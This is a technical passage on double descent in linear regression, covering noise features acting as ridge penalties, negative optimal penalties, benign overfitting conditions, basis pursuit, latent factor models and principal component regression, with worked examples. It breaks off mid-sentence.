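A ridge penalty can't make up for not knowing which features matter. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with the best penalty at every size, removing the weakest features first lowered the error up to a point, while removing features at random or strongest first only raised it. Applied to the 1/j² example, their formula gives a test error of about 0.66 with all 100 features, so tuning the penalty barely improves on 0.667. With the best 15 features, the error is about 0.11. In practice, the order would have to be estimated from data, and neither calculation includes the added error from ordering the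 features wrongly.

Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, found a similar pattern with features that are far from normally distributed. Their features are D waves of different frequencies. The analyst observes n of D points and fits p of the waves, both chosen at random. They extended an earlier noiseless analysis by Belkin, Hsu and Xu to noisy data and to models below the threshold. Past the threshold, the error again falls until p = D.

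This case differs from the normal one in two ways. First, when the analyst observes more than half the points and the noise is low enough, the curve has a first descent even when the waves are added in random order. With 90% of the points and no noise, the error in the coefficients falls from 1 to 0.6 at p = 0.6D, becomes infinite at 0.9D and ends at 0.1. Second, under the formulas, using all D waves is best whenever the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 1. This requirement is weaker than in the normal case because, with all D waves in the model, the training rows are perpendicular and equally long, so the fit doesn't amplify the noise.

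### Signal that no finite model contains

In many problems, no finite set of features captures the whole signal. Hastie and colleagues model this with a possibly infinite supply of independent, equally scaled features, of which the analyst sees only the first p. They call this setting "misspecified" because the model always omits some features. Their limit for large n and p has the same terms as the exact formula, although their definition of risk leaves out the noise in the new label. The features don't need to be normally distributed, as long as they are independent, share a common distribution and don't produce extreme values too often.

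The shape of the curve now depends on how quickly the omitted signal shrinks. Hastie and colleagues take it to be

$$
B=r^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\right)^{-\alpha},
$$

where a larger α means that the early features carry more of the signal. The first n features leave out half the signal when α = 1 and a sixteenth when α = 4. With a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, their formula, with the label noise added back, gives these minima on the two sides of the peak:

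| α | Lowest error with p < n | Lowest error with p > n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 at p = 0 | 0.92 at p = 4.0n |
| 2 | 0.90 at p = 0.3n | 0.74 at p = 2.1n |
| 3 | 0.67 at p = 0.5n | 0.61 at p = 1.7n |
| 4 | 0.47 at p = 0.5n | 0.52 at p = 1.5n |

The best model lies past the threshold when features added after p = n still carry useful signal, and below it when the earlier features carry most of the signal. Hastie and colleagues prove that the minimum lies past the threshold whenever the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) exceeds 1 and α is at most 1 + 1/SNR. In that case, the signal captured grows too slowly with p for any model below the threshold to beat the model with no features. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the table it requires α to be at most 1.04, yet the larger model also has lower error at α = 2 and α = 3. The larger model does better in the table only where the achievable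 error is fairly high.

Past its minimum, the error rises again, even though every new feature is informative. The recovered signal is nA/p, and A can't exceed the total signal r², so at p = 100n the model recovers at most 1% of the signal. As p grows, the recovered signal and the amplified noise both vanish, and the error approaches r² + σ², the error of the model with no features. It approaches this limit from below if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise it approaches from above, and every model past the threshold has a higher error than the model with no features.

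Xu and Hsu (2019), in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*, object that varying p/n in this setting changes the statistical problem. If the number of training examples n is fixed, the curve can be read as describing a single problem with an infinite list of features. But the assumed decay depends on p/n, so changing n also changes the true coefficients. The table can therefore guide the choice of model size for a given dataset, but it doesn't show how that choice should change as the analyst collects more data.

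### What depends on equal scale

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the equal-scale result as "a statement about an isotropic linear model with the specific minimum-norm estimator". Isotropic means that the inputs vary equally in every direction. The formula for p ≤ n − 2 holds without this condition, for independent normal features of any scale, because below the threshold, changing a feature's units rescales its coefficient and leaves the predictions unchanged.

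Past the interpolation threshold, the scale of the features affects test error because the minimum-norm solution relies mainly on the features that vary most. If those are the informative ones, the model loses much less than the fraction 1 − n/p of the signal.

Xu and Hsu give feature j a variance of j^(−κ), with κ > 0, and draw the true coefficients at random with equal variance. They add features in order of decreasing variance. A feature's usefulness is its variance times its squared coefficient, so on average this order also runs from most to least useful. They prove that, without label noise, the model with all the features has lower test error than every model below the interpolation threshold, for any κ.

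Their case with κ = 2 is comparable to the 1/j² example because the features decline in usefulness at the same rate. With 40 examples, 100 features and no label noise, the best model below the threshold has an error of about 0.048 in both cases, taking the total signal as 1. Using all 100 features raises the error to 0.6 if the features are equally scaled, but lowers it to about 0.024 if their variances follow the 1/j² pattern, even though the signal, the order in which features are added and the model size are the same. Noise can reverse this improvement. Xu and Hsu find that if noise dominates the error, the best model again uses almost no features.

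How much signal is lost also depends on the fitting method. When only a few features are informative, Muthukumar and colleagues recover the signal with a two-step method that first looks for the informative features, then uses all the features to fit the remaining noise exactly. With far more features than examples, this does little harm because the noise spreads over many small coefficients. Methods that fit the data exactly with only a few features are more sensitive to noise, because they concentrate it in the features they select.

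Three results therefore apply to minimum-norm regression on equally scaled features: the return to the error of a model with no features, the turning point at (n + 1)/(1 − σ/r), and the recovered fraction n/p. Irrelevant features with very low variance can instead act almost exactly like a ridge penalty. Features that are noisy measurements of a few hidden factors are another exception, because their shared signal makes the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others.

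## Irrelevant features as a penalty and as a distraction

Adding columns of random numbers to a regression can lower its test error, even though they carry no information about the target. When there are many such columns and each has very low variance, the minimum-norm solution behaves almost exactly like ridge regression. But if the columns vary as much as the informative features, the solution uses them to fit most of the signal.

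### Noise columns as a ridge penalty

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, proved the first of these statements. Their proof starts from the formula for the minimum-norm coefficients of a model with more features than training examples:

$$\hat b = X^{T}(XX^{T})^{-1}y .$$

The matrix XXᵀ has one row and one column for each training example, and its entries measure how similar two examples are. Ridge regression has the same form with one change:

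$$\hat b_{\text{ridge}} = X^{T}(XX^{T}+\Lambda I)^{-1}y, \qquad \Lambda = n\lambda .$$

Here I is the identity matrix, so the penalty adds Λ to every diagonal entry. The factor n appears because the earlier definition of ridge regression averages the squared training errors. Kobak and colleagues add them up instead, so Λ is the penalty in their notation.

Appending a matrix Z, made of q columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance Λ/q, changes the matrix to invert to XXᵀ + ZZᵀ. Each diagonal entry of ZZᵀ is a sum of q squares that average Λ/q, so it is close to Λ. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of q products that average zero, and its typical size is Λ/√q. As q grows, ZZᵀ approaches ΛI, and the coefficients of the original features approach the ridge coefficients. The noise columns also have coefficients, but their combined effect on a new prediction shrinks in proportion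 to 1/√q.

The enlarged model still fits every training label exactly. Its noise columns fit the part of the labels that ridge regression would leave as training error, and they add almost nothing to predictions for new examples. In the earlier example with two houses and two features, a ridge penalty of λ = 0.09 cut the spurious garden coefficient from 1 to 0.1. A thousand noise columns, each with a variance of 0.00018, would have about the same effect without any penalty.

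Kobak and colleagues checked the result on simulated data with 64 training examples and 50 weakly correlated features, all equally useful. The best ridge penalty was Λ = 31. They replaced the penalty with q noise columns, each with variance 31/q. Test error peaked when the total number of columns reached 64, then fell towards the error of well-tuned ridge regression, coming very close with about 200 noise columns. In another run they fixed the variance of each noise column at 1, so each new column strengthened the implicit penalty. The error reached a minimum and then rose as more columns were added. An analyst could therefore choose the number of noise columns by cross-validation, which the researchers call a "bizarre but viable" way to regularise a model.

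Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, report the same effect in the limit of very large n and p. Their model has strong features with high variance and weak features with low variance. When the weak features are pure noise, an unpenalised fit to all the features can match the best-tuned ridge regression on the strong features alone.

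### When the best explicit penalty is zero or negative

If weak features already supply a penalty, an analyst who adds another may shrink the coefficients too much. Kobak and colleagues noticed this in data from a study of liver toxicity in 64 rats, which included the activity of 3,116 genes and ten clinical measurements. They used ridge regression to predict each measurement from the genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a clearly positive penalty gave the lowest cross-validated error, and much smaller penalties led to overfitting. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten measurements. For four others, the best penalty was larger but barely improved on a penalty close to zero.

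A simulation reproduced the pattern, again with 64 examples, and with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. All features had the same true coefficient, and each pair had a covariance of 0.1. The best penalty was negative once the model had more than about 600 features, and at 1,000 features it was Λ = −150.

The variances in this simulation show why. With 1,000 features, the direction in which all of them rise and fall together has a variance of 101 and carries the whole signal. The other 999 directions have a variance of 1 each and carry none. By the argument for noise columns, they act like a penalty of about 999, which is too large for this problem. The explicit penalty of −150 cancels some of the resulting shrinkage.

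A negative penalty enlarges coefficients. For a direction with singular value d, a penalty of −150 replaces the factor 1/d with the larger factor d/(d² − 150). This is safe only if every d² is well above 150. Kobak and colleagues fitted 2,000 random Fourier features to 64 images of handwritten digits, using 100 random training sets. In 80 of the sets, the smallest squared singular value was above 100, and the best penalty on average was about −80. In the other 20, the error diverged at some negative penalties.

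Earlier theorems that seemed to rule out negative penalties relied on assumptions that the simulation doesn't meet. Hoerl and Kennard, who introduced ridge regression in 1970, proved that some positive penalty always beats no penalty when the model has fewer features than examples. Hastie and colleagues, among others, extended the result to larger models, but they assumed that the true coefficients point in a random direction. In the simulation, the coefficients point in the direction of highest variance. Perfect alignment is unlikely in real data, but Kobak and colleagues think partial alignment is common. Their reason is that principal component regression, which keeps only high-variance directions, often predicts well.

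Richards and colleagues analyse how alignment affects the best ridge penalty. In their model, the best method that is linear in the labels penalises each direction in inverse proportion to the expected squared coefficient there. Ordinary ridge regression penalises every direction equally, so it is ideal only if the expected squared coefficients are the same in all directions. In that case, a penalty of zero is best only in the limit of no noise. If the coefficients are larger in high-variance directions, they find that an exact fit can beat every positive penalty even with noisy labels, provided the signal-to-noise ratio is high enough. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) likewise says that the optimal penalty can be zero or negative in certain high-dimensional problems with a moderate signal-to-noise ratio.

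Noise rows can have the same effect as noise columns. Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, added fake training examples with random features and an answer of zero. If the features have variance 1, then m fake rows act roughly like a penalty of Λ = m. For independent, equally variable features that are all informative, their approximation gives the best explicit penalty as

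$$\Lambda_{\text{best}} = \frac{s\sigma^2}{r^2} - m ,$$

where r² is again the total signal. With 30 features and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, three fake rows already supply all the shrinkage the model needs, and any more call for a negative penalty. This can happen in a small model with plenty of data and uncorrelated features, unlike the cases that Kobak and colleagues studied.

The noise rows also produced double descent in a model with only 15 features. Ullah and Welsh conclude that shrinkage causes the second descent, and that adding parameters is just one way to shrink a model. Their experiments support this explanation of the second descent, but the peak before it still depends on the threshold, since Ullah and Welsh too trace the peak to small singular values.

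### Noise features in decision trees

Noise features can also regularise methods other than regression. In *Getting Better from Worse*, Mentch and Zhou (2020) tested them in bagging, which averages many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data. They compared the results with random forests, which also restrict each split in a tree to a random subset of the features.

Their simulated data had 100 training examples and five equally useful features, to which they added up to 250 columns of independent noise. They repeated each experiment 500 times. The benefit depended on how noisy the answers were:

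| Signal-to-noise ratio | Effect of adding independent noise features to bagging |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Error kept falling, and beat the best random forest from about 25 noise features |
| 0.05 | Similar, but with a smaller improvement |
| 0.09 | Error levelled off at about 50 noise features, above that of the best random forest |
| 0.14 | Error fell until about 50 noise features, then rose |
| 0.42 and 0.71 | Error rose markedly as noise features were added |

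These problems are very noisy. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.14, even a perfect model would explain only about 12% of the variance in the answers. Mentch and Zhou also tried noise features correlated with the informative ones, which makes them redundant rather than irrelevant. Some of these still helped at higher signal-to-noise ratios.

The proposed mechanism resembles shrinkage. As noise features are added, the chance grows that at least one of them will look as useful as a given informative feature. The informative feature then appears in fewer trees, so its average effect on the prediction is smaller. This reduces overfitting when the apparent effects are mostly noise, but loses useful signal when they are mostly real.

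On 14 real datasets, Mentch and Zhou tuned both the number of added features and their correlation with the original ones, and added noise to the answers. Their method soon beat ordinary bagging on 12 of the datasets, by a margin that grew with the added noise. The two exceptions had the most features, 468 and 1,142. A lasso model, which penalises the sum of absolute coefficients and sets many of them to zero, kept only about 17% and 4% of these features. Mentch and Zhou suggest that the two datasets already contained so many noisy features that adding more did not help.

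The result means that random numbers can count as statistically significant predictors when analysts judge a feature's importance by removing it and measuring the loss of accuracy. A gain in accuracy from added features is therefore weak evidence that they contain information about the answer, unless the analyst compares them with random features or has already tuned the regularisation.

### Irrelevant features at the scale of the signal

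The equivalence with ridge regression requires the variance of each noise column to shrink as the number of columns grows. Ullah and Welsh object that this seldom happens unless an analyst constructs the columns that way. Irrelevant features in real data can have any variance, and analysts usually rescale every feature to a variance of 1 before fitting.

Adding q noise columns with variance 1 acts on the informative coefficients like a penalty of roughly Λ = q, which grows without limit as q increases. An informative feature with variance 1 has a sum of squares of about n over the n training examples. If there are few such features, the fit keeps about n/(n + q) of each coefficient, which agrees with the fraction n/p for equally scaled features. In a simulation with 50 examples and 50 informative features, Ullah and Welsh added 25, 50 and then 250 noise columns. The informative coefficients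 shrank steadily towards zero, with the largest ones shrinking fastest.

The same researchers plotted test error for real genetic data, in which features are strongly correlated and the informative ones are mostly unknown. They predicted the average grain length of 332 rice varieties from 1,867 markers on one chromosome, adding the markers in their order along the chromosome. They trained on 300 varieties, tested on 32 and averaged over 100 random splits. The curve showed double descent, with its lowest point beyond the threshold. Test error also dropped noticeably just after the 800th marker, where a marker with a known link to grain length entered the model. Part of the improvement in the larger models therefore came from new signal, not from shrinkage alone.

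Muthukumar and colleagues measure the damage from irrelevant features with two quantities, survival and contamination. Survival is the fraction of an informative feature's true coefficient that remains in the fitted model. Contamination is the size of the false predictions that the irrelevant features add, relative to the original signal.

They derive both effects for the case where the features are waves and the n training points are evenly spaced. If the model has p waves, each low-frequency wave has p/n − 1 copies, which complete n, 2n, 3n and so on more cycles than it does. Because of aliasing, the copies are identical to the original wave at the training points, but at other points they are unrelated to the answer.

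Suppose the informative wave has variance μ₀ and its copies have variances μ₁, …, μ_K, where K = p/n − 1. The training data cannot distinguish between the waves, so the minimum-norm solution divides the signal among them in proportion to their variances. This gives

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\mu_0}{\mu_0+\sum_{l=1}^{K}\mu_l}, \qquad \text{contamination} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\mu_l^2}}{\mu_0+\sum_{l=1}^{K}\mu_l}.$$

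Without label noise, the test error is the signal variance times (1 − survival)² + contamination². If the informative wave has a variance of 1, the formulas give:

| Irrelevant copies | Variance of each | Survival | Contamination | Test error as a share of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
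| 99 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Survival depends only on the total variance of the irrelevant copies relative to the informative wave, while contamination also depends on how evenly that variance is spread. Spreading a fixed total over more, weaker copies reduces contamination because their separate errors partly cancel.

The fit treats label noise the same way it treats signal, preserving it where survival is high and dispersing it where survival is low. A model that fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well therefore needs survival close to 1 for the waves that carry the signal and close to 0 for most of the others. Muthukumar and colleagues compare this to a filter that lets only low frequencies through. For the error to vanish as data accumulates, the number of surviving waves has to grow more slowly than n.

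A ridge penalty also fits this description. Muthukumar and colleagues show that it is equivalent to adding one artificial column per training example. Each column is nonzero for its own example and zero for every new one, so it absorbs part of the labels but can't contaminate a prediction. This is why a penalty helps with amplified noise but makes lost signal worse, since it lowers survival further. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) later derived upper and lower bounds on survival and contamination for models that fit yes-or-no labels as well as numerical ones.

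### Benign overfitting

The wave example has an unusually tidy structure. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) found conditions for benign overfitting in a much broader class of problems. They call overfitting benign if the minimum-norm solution fits noisy labels exactly and its test error still approaches the lowest possible value as n grows.

They describe the inputs by their variances along perpendicular, uncorrelated directions, in decreasing order μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₃ and so on. These are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The theorem relies on two ways of counting the directions that remain after the first k, which they call effective ranks:

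$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i}{\mu_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2}.$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If a few of them account for most of the variance, both ranks are small even when there are infinitely many directions. R_k is always at least as large as r_k.

The first rank separates strong directions from weak ones. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. The first k* directions count as strong, and the rest are numerous and even enough to act together like a ridge penalty. If k* is smaller than a fixed fraction of n, the extra test error caused by label noise is, up to constant factors,

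$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The first term is the usual error in estimating k* coefficients from n examples. The second is the error that noise fitted along the weak directions adds to new predictions. If k* is not small compared with n, the extra error is at least a fixed fraction of σ², however much data there is.

The theorem also bounds the signal lost by a multiple of √(r₀/n) when r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance, is smaller than n. Overfitting is therefore benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero. This means that the total variance is small compared with n times the largest variance, there are few strong directions relative to n, and there are far more weak directions than training examples.

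A covariance with five strong directions meets all three conditions. Suppose each strong direction has a variance of 1, and n² weak directions each have a variance of n^(−1.5). The weak variances add up to √n, so the rank r₀ is 5 + √n, which is too small to reach bn. The ranks r₁ to r₄ are also too small. After the five strong directions, r₅ and R₅ both equal n², so k* is 5 once n is larger than b.

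| Quantity that must tend to zero | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| r₀/n | 0.15 | 0.0105 |
| k*/n | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| n/R_{k*} | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

With 100 examples, this model's 10,000 weak directions have a total variance of 10, so they act like a penalty of Λ = 10. Each strong direction has a sum of squares of about 100, so the fit keeps roughly 100/110, or 91%, of its coefficient. With 10,000 examples, it keeps about 99%. The weak directions absorb nearly all the label noise and spread it so thinly that it barely affects new predictions.

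Suppose there are infinitely many directions, and the i-th has variance 1/i². The total variance is only about 1.64, so r₀/n tends to zero and the signal is preserved. But r_k is only slightly larger than k + 1, because the largest remaining variance is always a sizeable share of the remaining total. r_k therefore reaches bn only after about bn strong directions, so k* is larger than n and the second condition fails. The extra error never falls below a fixed fraction of the noise variance. In Xu and Hsu's example with the same 1/j² pattern, using all the features was best without noise, but with noise of any fixed size, that advantage disappears as n grows.

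Equal variances fail for the opposite reason. With n² directions of variance 1, k* is 0 and n/R₀ is 1/n, so the noise adds almost no error. But r₀/n equals n, so the model loses nearly all the signal. Overfitting is benign when a few high-variance directions carry the signal and very many low-variance ones absorb the noise.

Bartlett and colleagues show that infinite sequences of features rarely achieve this balance. If the variances follow i^(−α) / (ln(i + 1))^β, overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. The balance is much easier to achieve with a finite number of features that grows faster than n. For example, overfitting is not benign when the variances simply fall exponentially. Adding the same small variance ε to each of p directions makes it benign, provided that p grows faster than n and the total εp is small compared with n, but not exponentially small.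 This is close to the setup of Kobak and colleagues, in which weak noise spread over many dimensions makes an exact fit safe.

Muthukumar and colleagues show that an exact fit needs many more dimensions than samples to be harmless. For normally distributed features, even an ideal exact fit, chosen with knowledge of the true coefficients, has an extra error of about σ²n/p when p is much larger than n. If p is a fixed multiple of n, this error does not shrink to zero as n grows. When only a few directions are informative, any exact fit therefore needs many irrelevant directions to be harmless, whereas a method that allows some training error does not.

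Ullah and Welsh cite their own results as evidence that overfitting noise is not always benign. Their results are consistent with the theorem, since noise columns with a variance of 1 make r₀ grow with every column and eventually violate the first condition. It is less clear whether the theorem applies to neural networks. Very wide networks can behave like linear models with a finite but enormous number of features, whose variances may decay slowly enough for overfitting to be benign. But Bartlett and colleagues assume that the inputs are linear mixtures of independent components, and they acknowledge that the features of such networks don't satisfy this assumption.

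### Exact fits that use few features

Minimum-norm regression loses signal on equally scaled features because it spreads every coefficient over many columns. Basis pursuit also fits the training data exactly, but it minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of the sum of their squares. Suppose the only training example has feature values of 1 and 0.5 and an answer of 2. The minimum-norm solution is (1.6, 0.8), while basis pursuit gives (2, 0), because using only the first feature makes the sum of the absolute coefficients smallest. With n training examples, basis pursuit needs at most n nonzero coefficients, however many features are available.

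Ju, Lin and Liu (2020), in *Overfitting Can Be Harmless for Basis Pursuit, But Only to a Degree*, analysed it for p independent, equally scaled normal features, of which s are informative. They bound the length of the error in the coefficients, whose square is the extra test error. With high probability, this length is at most

$$\sigma\left(2+8\left(\frac{7n}{\ln p}\right)^{1/4}\right)$$

to a close approximation, if s is small enough and p lies between (16n)⁴ and exp(n/(1792s²)). The bound falls as p grows, so basis pursuit also has a second descent. This descent is very slow, because p enters only through its logarithm, but it continues until p is exponentially large in n. In minimum-norm regression, the error falls quickly past the threshold and soon rises again.

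The number of informative features determines how far test error can fall. At the upper limit of p, the bound becomes σ(2 + 32√14·√s), so the guaranteed test error grows roughly in proportion to s. A larger s also lowers this limit on p, because s² appears in the exponent. When p is large enough, some irrelevant columns will closely resemble informative ones on the training examples. Basis pursuit then picks the wrong columns, and its error rises towards that of a model with no features.

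Signal strength doesn't appear in the bound. For minimum-norm regression with equally scaled features, the exact formula for test error implies that the lowest extra error past the threshold is about 2rσ − σ² when n is large, so this error grows with signal strength. Ju and colleagues saw the same contrast in simulations with 500 examples, 100 informative features and a noise level of 0.01. When they raised the signal's standard deviation from 0.1 to 1, the minimum-norm error changed considerably, while the basis pursuit error hardly changed during its descent. Basis pursuit has the advantage when the signal is strong and few features carry it.

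Even with a single informative feature, the theorem requires about 103,000 training examples and more than 10²⁴ features, which is far from practical sizes. Ju and colleagues say that the constants may be loose, and their simulations show the predicted trends at much smaller sizes. They also note that the lasso, which doesn't fit the noise exactly, can reach a lower error than either kind of exact fit.

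Basis pursuit keeps the signal but, like other exact fits that use few features, it concentrates the noise in the features it selects. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that this adds an error of at least the order of σ²/ln(p/n) to any such method, even when there is no signal. If p grows as n², the extra error of the ideal exact fit falls as 1/n, while that of basis pursuit can't fall faster than 1/ln n. In their simulations of pure noise, the error of basis pursuit decreased only slightly as features were added.

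Their two-step method, described in the previous section, avoids both problems. With a suitable way of finding the informative features, its extra error is of the order of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{s\ln(p/s)}{n}+\frac{n}{p}\right).$$

The first term is the error from finding and estimating s informative features among p candidates, which no method can avoid in the worst case. The second is the error from fitting the noise exactly. Adding irrelevant features raises the first term slowly and lowers the second quickly. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100,000 candidates, the two terms are about 0.09σ² and 0.01σ² before constant factors. For basis pursuit, the noise term is σ²/ln(p/n), or about 0.22σ².

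## Redundant features that measure a few hidden factors

Redundant features add information about the answer because each measures the hidden factors with its own error, and these errors tend to cancel when a model averages over many features. Irrelevant features can absorb noise or shrink coefficients, but they add no information about the answer. In Hastie and colleagues' latent space model, where the features are redundant in this way, test error keeps falling as the number of features grows past the interpolation threshold, and it is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

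### The latent space model

Suppose house prices depend on a few underlying qualities, such as size and comfort, that nobody records. The table instead holds floor area, number of rooms, heating bills and so on, and each column reflects a mixture of the hidden qualities plus some error. For house i and feature j, the model is

$$y_i = \xi_i+\sum_{k=1}^{s}\theta_k z_{ik}, \qquad x_{ij}=u_{ij}+\sum_{k=1}^{s}w_{jk}z_{ik}.$$

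Here zᵢₖ is the value of hidden factor k, and the s factors are independent with variance 1. The vector wⱼ of weights wⱼₖ gives the mixture of factors that feature j measures, and uᵢⱼ is its measurement error. The label noise ξᵢ has variance σ². Each wⱼ has length 1 and each uᵢⱼ has variance 1, so signal and error each contribute half of every feature's variance. Hastie and colleagues also assume that the p features together cover all the factors equally well.

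Every feature in this model correlates with the hidden factors, and the best linear predictor generally uses all p features. But the answer depends on only s directions in feature space, so the informative dimension stays at s no matter how many features the analyst adds.

### Why more features keep helping

If each feature is a single factor plus an independent error of variance 1, the average of p features estimates the factor with an error variance of 1/p. With s factors, a suitable weighted average of the features estimates each factor with an error variance of s/p, which is 0.01 for 20 factors and 2,000 features.

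Even the best linear predictor has some error because it sees the features and not the factors. Writing r² for the sum of the squared weights θₖ, which is the total signal, the part of the answer it cannot predict has variance

$$\sigma^2+\frac{s}{s+p}\,r^2 .$$

The second term plays the same role as omitted signal in the equal-scale model. It shrinks towards zero as p grows, even though s stays fixed.

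The minimum-norm solution finds roughly the right average without any information about the factors. The s informative directions each have variance 1 + p/s, because all the features that measure a factor rise and fall with it. The other p − s directions contain only measurement error and have variance 1. Since the minimum-norm solution relies mainly on high-variance directions, it keeps most of the signal. As p grows, the fraction it keeps levels off at about n/(n + s), or 95% with 400 examples and 20 factors, whereas in the equal-scale model the fraction is n/p, which shrinks to zero.

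The following test errors come from Hastie and colleagues' formula for large n and p, with the unpredictable part added back. There are 400 training examples, 20 factors, a total signal of 1 and no label noise.

| Features fitted (p) | Unpredictable part | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 190 | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.048 | infinite |
| 500 | 0.038 | 0.19 |
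| 800 | 0.024 | 0.051 |
| 2,000 | 0.0099 | 0.015 |
| 20,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 |
| Limit of very large p | 0 | 0.0026 |

Below the threshold, the error is lowest at 190 features, where it is 0.18. This is far more features than there are factors, because at p = 20 the features are too noisy to estimate the factors accurately. The error peaks at p = n, as in ordinary regression. The labels are noiseless, but the part of them that the features can't predict acts as noise and produces the peak. By about 510 features, the error is lower than that of any model below the threshold.

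Past the peak, the unpredictable part and its amplification both decrease. The signal lost to shrinkage grows from about 0.0001 at 500 features to 0.0025 in the limit, but this increase is too small to reverse the descent.

Extra features can make up for poor measurements but not for a shortage of examples. Even with infinitely many features, the error depends on the number of examples per factor. The same formula gives an error of about 0.45 for 20 examples, 0.043 for 100 and 0.0026 for 400.

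Hastie and colleagues compared the formula with simulations that had 20 factors and averaged 100 runs per point. One set used noiseless labels and varied the number of examples. Another used 400 examples and varied the label noise. The simulations agreed with the formula, and the error fell throughout the range p > n.

### Why the best ridge penalty tends to zero

The measurement errors don't disappear completely as p grows. Like the noise columns in the previous section, they add almost the same amount to every diagonal entry of XXᵀ and comparatively little elsewhere. If Z is the matrix of factors, with one row per training example, then for large p

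$$XX^{T}\approx \frac{p}{s}\,ZZ^{T}+p\,I=\frac{p}{s}\left(ZZ^{T}+s\,I\right).$$

The expression in brackets has the form of ridge regression on the factors themselves, with penalty Λ = s. Hastie and colleagues trace this argument to Webb (1994) and Bishop (1995).

They then added an explicit ridge penalty, with 20 training examples per factor. For every penalty they tried, test error was lowest when p was much larger than n. A strong enough penalty removed the peak, and with the best penalty at each model size, test error fell steadily as they added features. For very wide models, the best penalty tended to zero, even in an example with noisy labels. In their equal-scale model with omitted signal, by contrast, well-tuned ridge regression did best near p = n.

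By the rule for equally variable features, the ideal penalty for regression on the factors is Λ = sσ²/r². In the noisy example, the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the total signal is 1, so the ideal penalty is 0.01s. Under the approximation above, the measurement errors already act as a penalty of s, a hundred times the ideal, and any further penalty makes the shrinkage worse. A slightly negative penalty per feature would help, as in the simulations by Kobak and colleagues. If the label noise had a larger variance than the signal, the built-in penalty would be too weak and the best explicit penalty would be positive.

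### Features that copy the answer

In an extreme version, the only hidden factor is the answer itself. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses such features to show that double descent isn't specific to neural networks. Wilson fits a linear model to "weakly informative" features of the form y + ε, where y is the answer and ε is noise with a variance of 1. The model's test error follows a double-descent curve similar to the one Wilson gets by widening the layers of a deep image classifier.

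This choice favors large models in three ways. The informative dimension is 1, so a few hundred examples are plenty. The answer has no noise of its own, so the average of enough copies reproduces it exactly. The copies also vary together, so the one informative direction has the highest variance. With 200 examples and only such copies as features, the formula behind the table gives a minimum error of about 0.02 for models below the threshold, reached at 100 features. Past the threshold, the error eventually falls to about 0.00003.

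Wilson's demonstration follows an earlier experiment by Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*. They drew 200 training answers and 20 features of the form y + ε, then added features that were pure noise. They also found a pronounced double-descent curve. There, the second descent occurs only because the added noise features regularise the fit. They do not improve measurement, since the first 20 features already contain all the information.

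The difference affects the best model size. For the 2020 design, the same formula gives a test error of 0.053 with just the 20 copies. The second descent reaches its lowest point, about 0.082, near 650 features, and the error then rises towards 1, the error of a model with no features. The two designs produce similar curves just past the threshold, but the widest model is best only when the added features keep measuring the answer.

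Wilson, Maddox and colleagues explain both curves by effective dimensionality, which counts how many directions in parameter space the training data determine. For a matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ and a constant α, it is the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), so eigenvalues much larger than α count as nearly 1 and those much smaller count as nearly 0. They use the matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. In their experiments, effective dimensionality rose up to the threshold and then fell along with test error, although they computed it from the training data alone.

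In linear regression, this explanation depends on how the features are scaled. The relevant eigenvalues are the squared singular values of X, and adding a column to X can't lower any of them. So if α and the units of the features are fixed, adding columns can't lower the effective dimensionality. Past the threshold, variance shrinks because the small eigenvalues grow.

### Regression on a few principal components

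If only a few directions matter, an analyst can look for them before fitting anything. Principal component regression finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, keeps the first k, and runs an ordinary regression on those. The regression then has k coefficients, even if the original table has many more columns.

In the latent space model, regressing on only the factor directions avoids the peak. If the analyst knows the 20 factor directions in the example with 400 training examples, this regression has a test error of about 0.10 with 190 features and 0.05 with 400, and the error falls to zero as p grows. The full regression has infinite error at 400 features.

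In practice the analyst must estimate the directions from the data. Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024) analyse this case in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, for features that are noisy mixtures of a few factors. Their formula for the test error holds in the limit of large n and p. In their main example, which has 10 factors, they compare the full regression with regressions on 8, 10 and 50 components. They conclude that keeping only the leading components regularises the model and prevents the peak at p = n.

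Their analysis uses a known result about how well an estimated direction matches the true one. If a factor direction has variance μ and all the noise directions have variance 1, the squared cosine of the angle between the true and estimated directions approaches

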